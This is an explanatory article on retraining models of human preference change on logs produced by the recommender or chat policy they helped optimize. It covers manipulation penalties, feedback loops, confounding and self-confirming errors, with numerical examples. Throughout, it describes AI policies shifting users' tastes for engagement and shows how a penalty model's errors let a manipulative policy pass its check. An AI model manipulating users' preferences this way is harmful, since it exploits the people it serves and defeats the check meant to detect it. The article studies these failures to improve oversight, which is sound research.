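# Retraining a model of human preference change on data its own AI policy produced

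## The loop between a policy, the people it changes and the model refitted to them

Recommender systems and chat assistants can change what their users want. Someone who opens a video feed every evening may come to like what it keeps offering, and someone who talks to a chat assistant every day may come to want the kind of answer it gives. Some researchers have therefore proposed that engineers train a model of how people's preferences change, use it to predict how a new system would affect its users, and penalize the system for changes that look like manipulation. After release, however, the preference model needs fresh data, which come from people whom the system has already influenced and who saw only what it showed them.

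### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule an AI system uses to choose what to show or say to a person, given the history so far. In a video feed, the policy picks the clips for the next screen. In a chat assistant, the policy is the language model that writes the next reply based on the conversation.

The *interaction log* records what the policy showed and how people responded. *EchoTrace* (2026), a simulation study of recommenders built on language models, defines the log as a set of triples, each containing a user, an item, and the time the user interacted with it. Such a log omits the items that the person saw and passed over, and one can infer little about a person's taste from a choice without knowing the alternatives. For a chat assistant, the log holds conversations and whatever reactions the interface collects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists thumbs up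 and down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns the following day.

A *human-dynamics model* is a learned model that predicts how a person's preferences and choices change with what they see. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built one for a simulated recommender in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Given a person's past choices and past slates (the lists of items they were offered), it outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so training compares the choices that the predicted preferences would produce with the choices in the log. This requires assuming a rule for how people choose based on their preferences.

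A *manipulation penalty* is a term in the policy's objective that lowers its score when the human-dynamics model predicts preference changes beyond an accepted baseline. Carroll and colleagues tried the person's initial preferences as one baseline and the *natural preference shift* as another. The natural preference shift is the change the model predicts under a *reference policy*, which in their case picks items at random. With simulated users, policies they trained for long-term engagement produced somewhat less of it under the penalty but stayed much closer to both baselines.

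A *refit* is one round of retraining the human-dynamics model on newer logs and then re-optimizing the policy against it. This differs from routinely updating a person's record. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at Yandex that recomputes its stored summary of a user when that user clicks an ad, and once a week for less active users. The system can therefore react to a person's latest behaviour long before anyone retrains the model that interprets it.

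### One turn of the loop

Suppose a video company has a log from an earlier policy. Its engineers fit a human-dynamics model, M₁, to that log, then optimize a new policy, π₁, using M₁ to simulate viewers. At each step, the policy proposes a slate, the model predicts a choice and the resulting preferences, and the simulated choice joins the history. This repeats for as many steps as the engineers want to look ahead. The policy's reward rises with engagement and falls with predicted preference change beyond the baseline.

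The engineers deploy π₁. Real viewers watch, skip and return, and their preferences change, partly as M₁ predicted and partly in other ways. The company logs the slates and the choices, fits M₂ to the new log (alone or together with the old one), and optimizes π₂ against M₂. This closes the loop, because π₁ shaped the data used to fit M₂, and M₂ determines how large a penalty π₂ receives.

If M₁ wrongly predicts that a long run of true-crime clips does not change a viewer's tastes, π₁ incurs no penalty for such runs and will show many of them if they hold attention. Viewers then come to prefer true crime. Whether M₂ captures this effect depends on the new log. If the log follows viewers from before the change and includes similar viewers who saw few such clips, the fit can attribute the change to the clips. If nearly everyone in the log has already watched true crime for months, M₂ may treat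 the preference as one they had before seeing the clips.

Chat developers already run parts of this cycle. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model whose developers trained classifiers to predict how users would react to a reply. They selected later training data by rejection sampling, generating several replies and keeping those that scored well on two of these classifiers, one for the chance that the user continues the conversation and one for the chance of a thumbs up. Besides immediate reactions like these, a human-dynamics model would also have to predict how a reply changes the reader, which is harder to learn from the same conversations.

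### What changes in the log between rounds

*Coverage* is how fully a log includes the actions, people and sequences that the model must make predictions about. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has to generalize to histories that only the new policy would produce, and they hope that training data from many diverse policies will help. Their simulated data came from a mixture of policies. If a company instead deploys one policy to everyone and refits the model on the resulting data, its new log is narrower than the one it started with.

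A toy example in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows what a narrow log leaves out. A viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video on offer. Watch time equals attention multiplied by quality. If the feed always shows videos of quality 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. A model that ignores attention and predicts watch time as twice the quality fits this log perfectly. For videos of quality 0.5 it predicts a watch time of 1, which is correct for the first such video. After that the viewer's attention declines and watch time falls towards 0.5. Only a log with runs of weaker videos would reveal the mistake, so a feed that never shows them keeps producing data that fit the wrong model. Researchers call such a model self-confirming.

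Which people appear in the log also changes, because some leave. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. They stop using the product, so later training data come only from native speakers. The developers may have trouble noticing the problem because the people it affects no longer appear in the data.

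Among chat assistants, people can also move from one product to another. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical language models on synthetic feedback. One copy received feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic, the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. On survey questions that were not in the training data and on which the parties differ widely, the copies gave different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the model family. Some of that gap may be random variation in training, but in every run the average difference followed the politics of the audience. The 90/10 split is a deliberate stress test, much stronger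 than any sorting they claim for the present market. The results show that who supplies the feedback can alter a model even when the questions stay the same.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users form beliefs about what the feed will offer next, and those beliefs help determine their next preferences. If real people are anything like this, a viewer who has stayed with π₁ for a year will respond to a slate differently from a newcomer with the same tastes, and a log made up mostly of long-standing users will be a poor basis for predicting how newcomers respond.

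Refitting the model can unintentionally move the baseline against which preference change is measured. Suppose a penalty allows a person's preferences to shift by up to 0.1 from their initial value, on a scale from zero to one. If each refit takes "initial" to mean the start of the newest log, five rounds can shift a person's preferences by 0.5 even though each round stays within the limit. Using a random policy as the reference avoids this resetting because its selection rule doesn't change between refits. But the model must still predict how random selection would affect people starting from the preferences the last policy left them with, and the log may contain hardly any random slates from which to learn this.

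### Why this is not ordinary staleness

Any model of behaviour goes out of date as the process that generates the data changes, which machine-learning researchers call *concept drift*. The usual response is to retrain. If viewers turn to football because a World Cup has started, retraining on a newer log makes the model more accurate. But in the loop above, the policy being evaluated causes the change, so it also produces the data used to evaluate it next time.

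Barboza (2026) points out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most standard definitions of concept drift identify a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes but not which part of the underlying process changed. Performative prediction is the study of models that alter the data they predict. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *performative drift*, which a deployed model causes, from *intrinsic drift*, which has other causes. Both can occur at once, and ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish them.

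Their own detector has to interfere with the system to tell whether the model is changing the data. It replaces some of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, swaps the pattern at intervals, and checks whether the incoming data follow the swaps. On synthetic data it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, and it detected less as fewer of the model's predictions were replaced. A team with only a log can't run this test, and in a log a sudden rise in true-crime viewing looks much the same whether the feed or a hit documentary caused it.

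### Kinds of feedback loop

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision affects. Their classification has become a common reference, and the reviews *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) both build on it. The five loops apply to a video feed and a chat assistant as follows:

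| Loop | What the decision changes | Video feed | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who is there for later decisions | Viewers who dislike the clips leave | Users who dislike the answers switch to a rival |
| Individual | The person | Interest in a topic grows with exposure | An opinion hardens after repeated agreement |
| Feature | The system's measurements of the person | Watch history fills up with what the feed offered | Stored notes on the user reflect topics the assistant raised |
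| Model | The data for training or testing the next model | Only clips on the screen can collect clicks | Only the reply that the user saw can collect a thumbs up |
| Outcome | The response, before the log records it | The top slot draws clicks whatever the clip | A closing question draws another message |

Several of these loops usually operate at once. A human-dynamics model exists to predict the individual loop, but the other four distort the data from which it must learn to do so. The shifting baseline has no row of its own because the classification covers predictive systems in general, and most of them have no penalty that needs a baseline.

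Pagan and colleagues also simulated each loop in a recommender that decides whether to show a single item to 1,000 users from two groups and retrains after every round. The effect of retraining depended on the loop. In the model-loop run, the system recorded responses only from users who received the recommendation. Its prediction error soon fell to about zero for the group more interested in the item. The error lasted far longer for the other group, and eventually shrank only because noise occasionally pushed a member over the threshold for a recommendation, which let the system record a response. In the outcome-loop run, receiving a recommendation raised a user's chance of clicking by 20%, and not receiving one lowered it by 20%. The recommender began without bias, but retraining made it a worse measure of interest, and its errors settled at about 0.2 for each group, in opposite directions.

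In the sampling-loop run, one group shrank from 504 users to 89. These are toy systems whose results follow from their built-in rules. For instance, users' interests polarized in the individual-loop run under the assumption that people lose interest in whatever the system withholds.

Fybish and Susnjak add a distinction that applies across the five. A loop can be self-fulfilling, as when a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, or self-negating, as when a prediction of readmission leads a hospital to arrange follow-up care that prevents it. A manipulation penalty that works creates a self-negating loop. The model predicts that certain clips would shift viewers' preferences, and the penalty prevents the shift by keeping the policy from showing them. The next log then contains no evidence of the effect, so a refit on that log alone cannot support the original prediction,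 even though it was correct.

### Why teams refit anyway

New videos appear, new users arrive, and tastes change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, treat frequent retraining on recent data as generally good practice, and ask how far anyone can trust an earlier evaluation once the model has changed. The same doubt applies to a human-dynamics model that passed its tests two refits ago. For chat assistants, there is an incentive to update more often. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trained on a fixed set of user conversations, suggests that a deployed model that updates continually on its own could bring major gains.

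Little research examines what happens over several rounds of retraining. Stoecker and colleagues looked for studies that tested ways to reduce bias in feedback loops over repeated model updates, in simulation or with live users. They screened 347 papers and kept 24. They also cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies relied on offline tests without model updates.

A frozen human-dynamics model grows stale and keeps the errors it had at release, so a team will refit it. The team then needs to know when refitting on the policy's own logs corrects those errors and when it preserves them.

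## What a manipulation penalty needs the model to predict

Some errors in a human-dynamics model matter more to the penalty than others. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues that introduced the method describes it in enough detail to work out which. The penalty compares a person's preferences under a new policy with two baselines, their initial preferences and the natural preference shift. A log contains none of the three, so the model has to predict them all.

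### From choices to preferences

The method represents a preference as a vector u and an item as a vector x, and models the item's value to the person as the dot product u·x. In the simulation both vectors are points on a circle, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the item matches the preference exactly and −1 when the two are opposite. A slate is a mix of content, such as mostly items near 60° or items spread evenly around the circle.

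Simulated people pick an item from a slate with probability proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by e^(β u·x), where β measures how consistently the person picks what they value. The researchers give the model this fixed rule, and all the model's inferences about preferences depend on it. A viewer who clicks on a bit of everything may have mild tastes or may be choosing carelessly, and the log looks much the same either way.

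Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce identical choices, in which case no amount of data can identify the right ones. In their experiments, restricting preferences to combinations of a few bell-shaped curves on the circle was enough to avoid this problem. When β was somewhat wrong, the model still estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation from the true dynamics, but larger errors in β made the estimates worse. A wrong β also made the model worse at predicting choices outside its training data, so a company could notice that error, but it has no such check on the preferences themselves.

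### The objective

Engagement is the sum of xₜ·uₜ over time, where xₜ is the item the person picks at step t and uₜ is what they want at that step. To measure how far a policy has moved someone from a baseline, the method revalues the same items using the baseline preferences and takes the difference. Subtracting this distance for both baselines, and weighting the terms equally as the experiments did, leaves an objective with three parts:

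Σₜ ( xₜ·uₜ + xₜ·u₀ + xₜ·nₜ )

Here u₀ is the person's initial preferences, and nₜ is their natural preferences at step t, meaning those they would have under random slates. The policy scores well by showing items that the person would value under all three sets of preferences.

Suppose a viewer's preferences start at 130° and random slates would have moved them to 80°, but a policy moves them to 270° and then shows her items at 270°. Each item is worth 1 under her current preferences, −0.77 under her initial ones and −0.98 under her natural ones, so the step scores −0.75. A policy that left her at 130° and showed her items there would score 2.64. If the model wrongly predicted that random slates would also have moved her to 270°, the first policy would have the same effect on her, but its score would rise from −0.75 to 1.23.

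The penalty therefore rests on four predictions:

- what a person will choose from a given slate;
- how their preferences will change under the policy in training;
- what they wanted at the start;
- how their preferences would have changed under the reference policy.

Running the model forward gives the first two. For the third, Carroll and colleagues train a network to infer initial preferences from later choices. The fourth is harder because no log records the same person under two policies. They train another network to reconstruct what each person did, given the estimate of their initial preferences, and then use it to predict what the person would have wanted had the slates been random.

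### Which baseline

Carroll and colleagues use random slates as a stand-in for their ideal, which is how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can do that, so the researchers settle for slates that at least aren't chosen to serve any goal. They also concede that any list of acceptable shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will fall on some harmless policies.

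Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. They object that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. If a feed of recipes changed that, the penalty would treat the change like any other departure from the random baseline. Ashton and Franklin want systems to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. This would give the model a fifth thing to predict, and they accept that a recommender might learn to shift meta-preferences too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also objects to equating manipulation with any significant change in preference, and points out that deciding whether a shift was harmful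 involves a dispute about values.

One alternative tries to remove the incentive to change people without penalizing the change itself. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, score each action as if the person's preferences had developed as they would under a default action. The policy then gains nothing by changing preferences, though it may still change them as a side effect. But the researchers note that beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the effects their method needs, so the designer still has to rely on a model to predict what preferences would have been under the default.

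Even perfect predictions would not settle which baseline to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives on small examples in which the dynamics are known exactly. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life if he took it up. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. An assistant that judges outcomes by the preferences he would have if left alone will push him into poetry, and so change what he wants. Requiring preferences to evolve exactly as they would have without the system avoids this, but in most of the examples the only policy that meets the requirement is to do nothing.

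In the same paper, Carroll and colleagues warn that if a system has already turned someone into a conspiracy theorist, an objective based on his "initial" preferences will keep him one. Periodic retraining may not help, they write, because when asked again he may say that he wants to stay as he is.

More recently, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose replacing the penalty with a limit on how far a policy may move a person's expected preferences from a baseline, both at each step and in total. They leave the baseline open, but suggest that it might be a human tutor for an educational system. That idea is appealing for chat assistants, because a policy of random replies would be a strange baseline. It also makes the prediction harder, because an assistant's logs contain no data on people whom a human tutor taught instead. Their formula compares averages, so if a team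 computed it over a whole population, a policy that pushed half its users one way and half the other could stay within the limit. They report no experiments, and they say that preference evolution "must be learned rather than assumed".

### What the simulation found

The true preferences are known in the 2022 simulation, so the researchers could check the model's predictions against them. The simulated people start near 130° and tend to adopt preferences they expect future slates to satisfy. They choose most consistently when their preferences are near 270°, so moving them there is most rewarding for an engagement-seeking policy. Random slates mostly move them the other way, towards 80°.

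Carroll and colleagues first trained policies directly on the simulated people, without a learned model. Over ten steps, the unpenalized long-term policy scored 7.49 for engagement but only 6.33 on the sum of the three terms, because the items it showed had slightly negative value under both initial and natural preferences. The penalized policy scored 5.28 for engagement, about 30% less, and 16.05 on the sum. Some improvement on the sum was expected because the penalized policy was trained to maximize it.

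They then trained policies inside the learned model, as a company would have to, and scored each one twice, using the true dynamics and using the learned model's own estimates. (Sums are as published and differ slightly from their parts through rounding.)

| Policy | Scored with | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | True dynamics | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
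| Unpenalized | Learned model | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Penalized | True dynamics | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| Penalized | Learned model | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

The penalized policy trained against the learned model reached 15.52 under the true dynamics, close to the 16.05 of the policy trained on the simulated people themselves. The learned model also ranked the penalized policy far above the unpenalized one.

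However, the model greatly overestimated the unpenalized policy's score, predicting 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Nearly all of the excess comes from the natural-preference column, where the model predicted 1.48 and the true value was −1.83. It predicted that people who had seen random slates would have quite liked what this policy showed, when they would have disliked it. The same column is off by a similar amount for the unpenalized policy that trained on the simulated people (2.05 predicted, −1.09 true), so the error does not come only from a policy exploiting the simulator it trained in. The column is much closer to the truth for the penalized policies, possibly because they keep people in the part of the circle where most of the training data lie.

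How much this matters depends on how a team uses the score. It didn't affect the choice between these two policies, but a team that approved any policy scoring above 7 would have approved the unpenalized one. Finer comparisons were also unreliable. The learned model scored the penalized policy trained inside it higher than the one trained on the simulated people, 15.15 to 14.87, but the true scores were in the opposite order, 15.52 to 16.05.

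### What the next log would lack

These results come from unusually good data. The log held 10,000 ten-step trajectories, and 7,500 of them were used for training. In half of the trajectories, the logging policy picked slates at random from 72 types, each concentrated on one region of the circle. In the other half, it showed the uniform slate, an even spread of all content, 80% of the time and otherwise picked from the same 72. As the paper describes them, neither rule depended on the person's earlier choices. Every trajectory also began with a person no recommender had yet influenced.

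The reference policy shows the uniform slate. This slate made up about 40% of the slates in the log, and if each step was an independent draw, more than 500 trajectories would have contained nothing else. The model was thus trained on hundreds of direct examples of natural preference shift, but it still got the natural-preference term badly wrong for the policies that changed people's preferences the most. Carroll and colleagues built the log this way to represent a company whose earlier systems had been similar to the reference policy, and they fitted their models to it once.

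Suppose a company deployed the penalized policy to everyone and refitted the model on the resulting log alone. To make training easier, the researchers had let their trained policies choose among only six slates, none of them uniform. The four predictions would fare as follows:

| Prediction | Evidence in the original log | Evidence in the penalized policy's log |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a slate | 72 slate types and the uniform slate, shown at random | Six slate types, which the policy picks to suit each person |
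| Change under the deployed policy | Practically no full sequence made up of its six slates | Plenty |
| Initial preferences | First choices of people not yet influenced | First choices of newcomers only |
| Change under random slates | About 40% of all slates, and hundreds of whole trajectories | None |

The refit would help with the second row, the deployed policy's effect on people, because the new log shows what the first model had to infer from other sequences. The prediction in the last row was the least accurate the first time, and the new log has no direct evidence on it, so the error may remain after the refit. The company could keep the original log in the training set, which helps as long as people still respond to random slates as they did then, or it could leave some users on the reference policy to supply new examples.

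Carroll and colleagues saw part of this problem. They warn that earlier policies may already have pushed people's preferences to extremes, and that a model which only predicts forward from there will miss some undesired effects. They therefore built the network that works backwards to estimate a person's initial preferences. It does not recover the rest of the person's state of mind, such as what they had come to expect from the feed. In tests, the network that predicts preferences under random slates did somewhat worse than the others. They attribute this partly to the rough starting estimate and partly to having to predict the effects of a policy other than the one that produced the data.

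They also say that modeling real people may require far more data, and more varied data, than modeling their simulated ones. They hope that logs from many policies will supply it. That seems reasonable for a first fit, when a company can draw on years of old systems and experiments, but less so for the third or fourth refit.

### The missing second fit

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have refitted a model of human preference change on data from the policy it helped to train. Several come close. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses an algorithm that keeps learning from its users as if their preferences were fixed, while its recommendations change them. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated people's opinions drift in response to a platform that sticks to one recommendation or occasionally tries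 another. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a platform repeatedly retrains a generative model on output that users have selected, and the users' preferences move towards whatever the model produces. However, the retrained model generates content rather than predicting how people change.

Research on chat assistants uses some of the same components. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a standard way to build a simulated user is to fine-tune a language model on logged conversations with the roles reversed, so that it learns to write the person's messages. Researchers also train assistants by reinforcement learning in conversation with simulated users. The choice of simulator may well affect the resulting assistant, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*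 (2026) claims to be the first systematic study of how it affects the assistant's ability to work with real people. A simulator of this kind predicts what someone will type next. For a manipulation penalty, it would also have to predict what the same person would be typing after a year with a different assistant, or with none, and the current assistant's logs don't record that.

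## How a policy's own logs can hide the model's errors

To learn what an action does to people, a model needs cases in which similar people received different actions, and a deployed policy may not produce any. If the policy always shows the same thing to people with the same history, the log never contains that history followed by a different action. The model will still predict the effect of the missing action, because its formula also covers cases outside the log. But that prediction depends on the form the engineers chose for the model, and they can't use the log to check it.

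### Ten thousand viewers and one action

Suppose 10,000 people watch a lot of sensational content, and the policy shows all of them more of it every week. Their preference score for such content rises by 0.05 a week on average. To keep things simple, assume the company can measure the score exactly. Its human-dynamics model has the form

weekly change = d + e·a

where d is the viewers' own drift, e is the effect of the policy, and a is 1 in a week when the policy pushes sensational content and 0 when it doesn't. In truth, d is 0.01 and e is 0.04. The company's model has 0.04 for drift and 0.01 for the policy's effect. Because a is 1 in every row of the log, both versions predict a rise of 0.05 and both fit perfectly. So does any other pair of numbers that adds up to 0.05.

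The manipulation penalty permits an influence of 0.02 a week. The policy passes because the model estimates its influence at 0.01 a week, but its true influence is 0.04. After ten weeks the score has risen by 0.5. The policy caused 0.4 of that rise, but the model attributes only 0.1 to it.

More data of the same kind would let the company estimate the sum very precisely, but it still wouldn't learn how the sum splits. If individual weekly changes vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 10,000 viewers has a standard error of 0.001 after one week and about 0.00014 after a year. Testing the model on a random slice of the log doesn't help either, since a is 1 there too.

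The split therefore depends on how the team fits the model. If training starts from the previous model's parameters, which already predict the average change correctly, it leaves them at 0.04 and 0.01. If the team instead trains from scratch with a small penalty on large parameters, a common default, the fit gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 0.025 and 0.025, and the policy fails. The viewers and the log are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on a setting that engineers usually choose for other reasons. With the first method the policy passes every time, so the company keeps it in place, and the next log again has a = 1 in every row.

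### When the policy follows the person's taste

Most policies do vary what they show, but that may not be enough. Control engineers met this problem decades ago, because safety or production often rules out switching off a plant's controller while they measure the plant. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, analyse a controller that sets its input in proportion to the system's latest output. Applied to a video feed, with p for a viewer's taste for sensational clips and u for the amount the feed shows, their example becomes

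pₜ₊₁ = α·pₜ + b·uₜ, with uₜ = g·pₜ

Here α is the share of the taste that would remain after a week without the clips, b is the clips' effect, and g is how strongly the feed responds to taste. Substituting the second equation into the first gives pₜ₊₁ = (α + bg)·pₜ, so we can estimate only the sum α + bg from the log.

If the viewer's true values are α = 0.8, b = 0.5 and g = 0.4, then α + bg = 1, and the viewer's taste holds steady because the feed replaces what would otherwise fade. A model with α = 0.96 and b = 0.1 also gives a sum of 1 and fits the logs equally well. If the clips stopped, about 11% of the taste would remain after ten weeks, but the model predicts 66%.

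The feed in this example shows different amounts to different viewers, but this variation doesn't reveal the model's error because the amount follows taste exactly. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing g doesn't help either, so even a company with a perfect record of its policy's rule couldn't detect the error from these logs. Switching between two rules can reveal it. If the feed spends some weeks at g = 0.2, the true sum drops to 0.9 while the wrong model predicts 0.98. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström show in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* that switching between enough controllers can always make a linear system as identifiable as it would be without feedback.

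Deploying a new policy after a refit is a switch of this kind, so combining logs from several rounds could reveal errors that the team would miss in logs from one round. This works only if the team keeps the older logs, people respond the same way in both periods, and the policy changes. In the example of the 10,000 viewers, the refit supports keeping the old policy, so the last condition isn't met.

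A single fixed rule can be informative if it has a longer memory than the viewer. Suppose the feed responds to last week's taste as well as this week's, and the model assumes that only this week's taste and clips affect next week's taste. Under that assumption, any further effect of last week's taste must have come through the feed, and the fit can use it to estimate b. But if last week's taste also affects next week's directly, the estimate will be wrong. Gustavsson and colleagues show that under a fixed linear controller, no test on the resulting data can in general determine whether it does, so engineers need to know in advance how many past steps matter. A neural network that takes in a person's whole history makes few such assumptions, but it will still attribute some of the change in taste to drift and some to influence, and that split may depend more on its architecture and training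 than on the viewers.

### Algorithmic confounding

In most recommender logs, the recommendations vary because the people do. *Algorithmic confounding* is the mixing of people's own tendencies with the system's influence in data collected while the system was choosing what they saw. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates recommenders that retrain on their own users' behaviour, and explains the confounding by a common cause. A person's preferences influence what she clicks today. They also influenced what she clicked last month, which determined what the system recommends today. A model that leaves out the recommendations will attribute some of their effect to her taste.

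Comparing viewers who saw the clips with viewers who didn't can overstate or understate the clips' effect. Suppose sensational clips raise any viewer's preference by 0.01 a week. If the feed sends them to viewers whose interest is already growing by 0.03 a week, and withholds them from viewers whose interest is flat, the two groups' preferences rise by 0.04 and 0. The clips then appear four times as influential as they are. If the feed instead sends them to viewers whose interest is fading by 0.03 a week, to win them back, that group's preference falls by 0.02 and the clips appear to reduce interest. An analyst with good records of the information the policy had about each viewer can sometimes correct such a comparison, but there is no comparison to correct for the 10,000 viewers.

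Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, note that recommender models are usually retrained on data pooled from all rounds, as if the rounds were independent. But each round's recommendations depend on earlier ratings, so the pooled estimate of people's preferences is biased unless the recommendations were completely random. In their example, one person likes drama and horror films and another likes drama and science fiction. The system recommends a drama to both, they rate it highly, and it keeps recommending dramas. The model therefore estimates that the two have the same taste, and the later data don't reveal the error because they include no ratings of science-fiction films, which only one of them likes.

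Both papers treat underlying preferences as fixed. A human-dynamics model has to separate the preference changes the system causes from those that happen on their own, so confounding affects its estimates of d and e as well as its estimate of what people want now.

### Three kinds of error

How long an error lasts depends on how it changes what the policy does. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that documentaries about rare diseases will leave viewers hooked on medical scares. The penalty keeps the policy from showing these documentaries, so later logs contain no evidence about whether the prediction is right.

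Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it by two conditions: each player's strategy is the best response to what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. If the company is one player and its viewers are the other, a self-confirming model meets both conditions, because the policy is optimal against the model and the model correctly predicts everything the policy leads people to do. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives the example of a government that wrongly believes low inflation would cause high unemployment. The government keeps inflation high, observes low unemployment, and never finds out that it could have had low inflation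 and low unemployment together.

When the model wrongly treats an action as harmless, the policy uses it, so the logs record its effects. Fudenberg and Levine argue that such mistakes tend to be discovered. In their example, a ruler takes a quarter of the peasants' corn in peacetime and all of it in wartime. An adviser sees from the records that the high tax brings in four times as much and recommends it for every year. The peasants stop planting, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler discovers the mistake. Fudenberg and Levine also calculate how well a decision-maker does with one familiar option and one untried option, on a measure where 0 means gaining nothing from the better option and 1 means doing as well as someone who knew the truth. Decision-makers who wrongly favoured the untried option, and valued each period at 0.9 of the one before, scored between 0.39 and 0.71. When they wrongly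 disfavoured it, they scored 0.97 in one case, 0.51 in another, and exactly 0 in a third, because there they never tried it.

That reassurance doesn't extend to a manipulation penalty, because the company can't see its influence the way the ruler could see his revenue. Its influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under another policy, and the company sees only that the score rose by 0.05 a week, as the model predicted. The example of the 10,000 viewers is therefore a case in which a wrongly adopted policy produces no evidence against itself. A refit could correct the error if the log included weeks before the policy began, when the score rose by only 0.01, and if nothing else changed at the same time. The log would also have to capture the change in preference. If viewers stop looking for other kinds of video, and the company logs only clicks on what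 it offers, even a good comparison may miss that change.

Errors in the baseline can survive even when the log has plenty of variation. Suppose newcomers' taste for sensational clips averages 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the penalty lets the policy raise a person's taste by up to 0.15 above normal. Normal starts at 0.30, so the policy raises users' taste to the limit of 0.45. At each refit, the company re-estimates normal as the average among current users, 70% of whom have been there long enough to reach the limit and 30% of whom are new. After the first refit, normal is 0.405 and the limit is 0.555. After the second, the limit is about 0.63. It keeps rising towards 0.80, and the newcomers' lower scores keep it from going higher.

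The company could correctly estimate every clip's effect on its current users and still make this error, because it measures those effects from the wrong baseline. The log contains the correct baseline in the records of people who have just arrived, but averaging those records with everyone else's obscures it.

### How a learner gets stuck

Self-confirming equilibrium describes a state that can last, but not whether someone who starts out uncertain will reach it. Economists and statisticians have studied that question in simple cases.

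Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. A two-armed bandit is a choice between two options with unknown average payoffs, where trying one reveals nothing about the other. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), who review this work in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, report that Rothschild found a positive probability that the seller never finds the best price, even if the seller plans perfectly, weighing the cost of each experiment against later profits. The result assumes that the seller values future profits less than present ones. If the better price does badly in a few early trials, trying it again may no longer be worth the expected cost. Rothschild called this failure to learn *incomplete learning*.

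Companies that refit a model rarely plan their experiments so carefully. They estimate the model and then optimize as if the estimate were exact, which control theorists call *certainty equivalence*. Lai and Robbins showed in 1982 that a learner who does this with repeated least-squares estimates can get stuck choosing actions at the edge of the allowed range. This disproved an earlier conjecture that such a learner's estimates converge to the true values.

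Keskin and Zeevi show that the trap can occur without an edge. In their example, each response equals θ·x plus noise, where x is the action and θ is an unknown sensitivity whose true value is 2.5. After every response, the learner re-estimates θ from all the data so far and sets the next action to the estimate minus 1. If the estimate reaches 1, the action becomes 0, the response is pure noise, and the estimate stops changing. Estimates close to 1 produce actions close to 0, and the responses then carry little information about θ, so unlucky noise can lead the learner into the trap. In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 steps, about 20% of the estimates converged to 1.

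In this linear model with normally distributed noise, the estimate provably converges to the wrong value with positive probability whenever the learner's range of possible estimates includes the trap and the action changes steadily with the estimate. If prior knowledge excludes the trap from that range, for instance because θ must be at least 2, the estimate converges to the true value with probability one.

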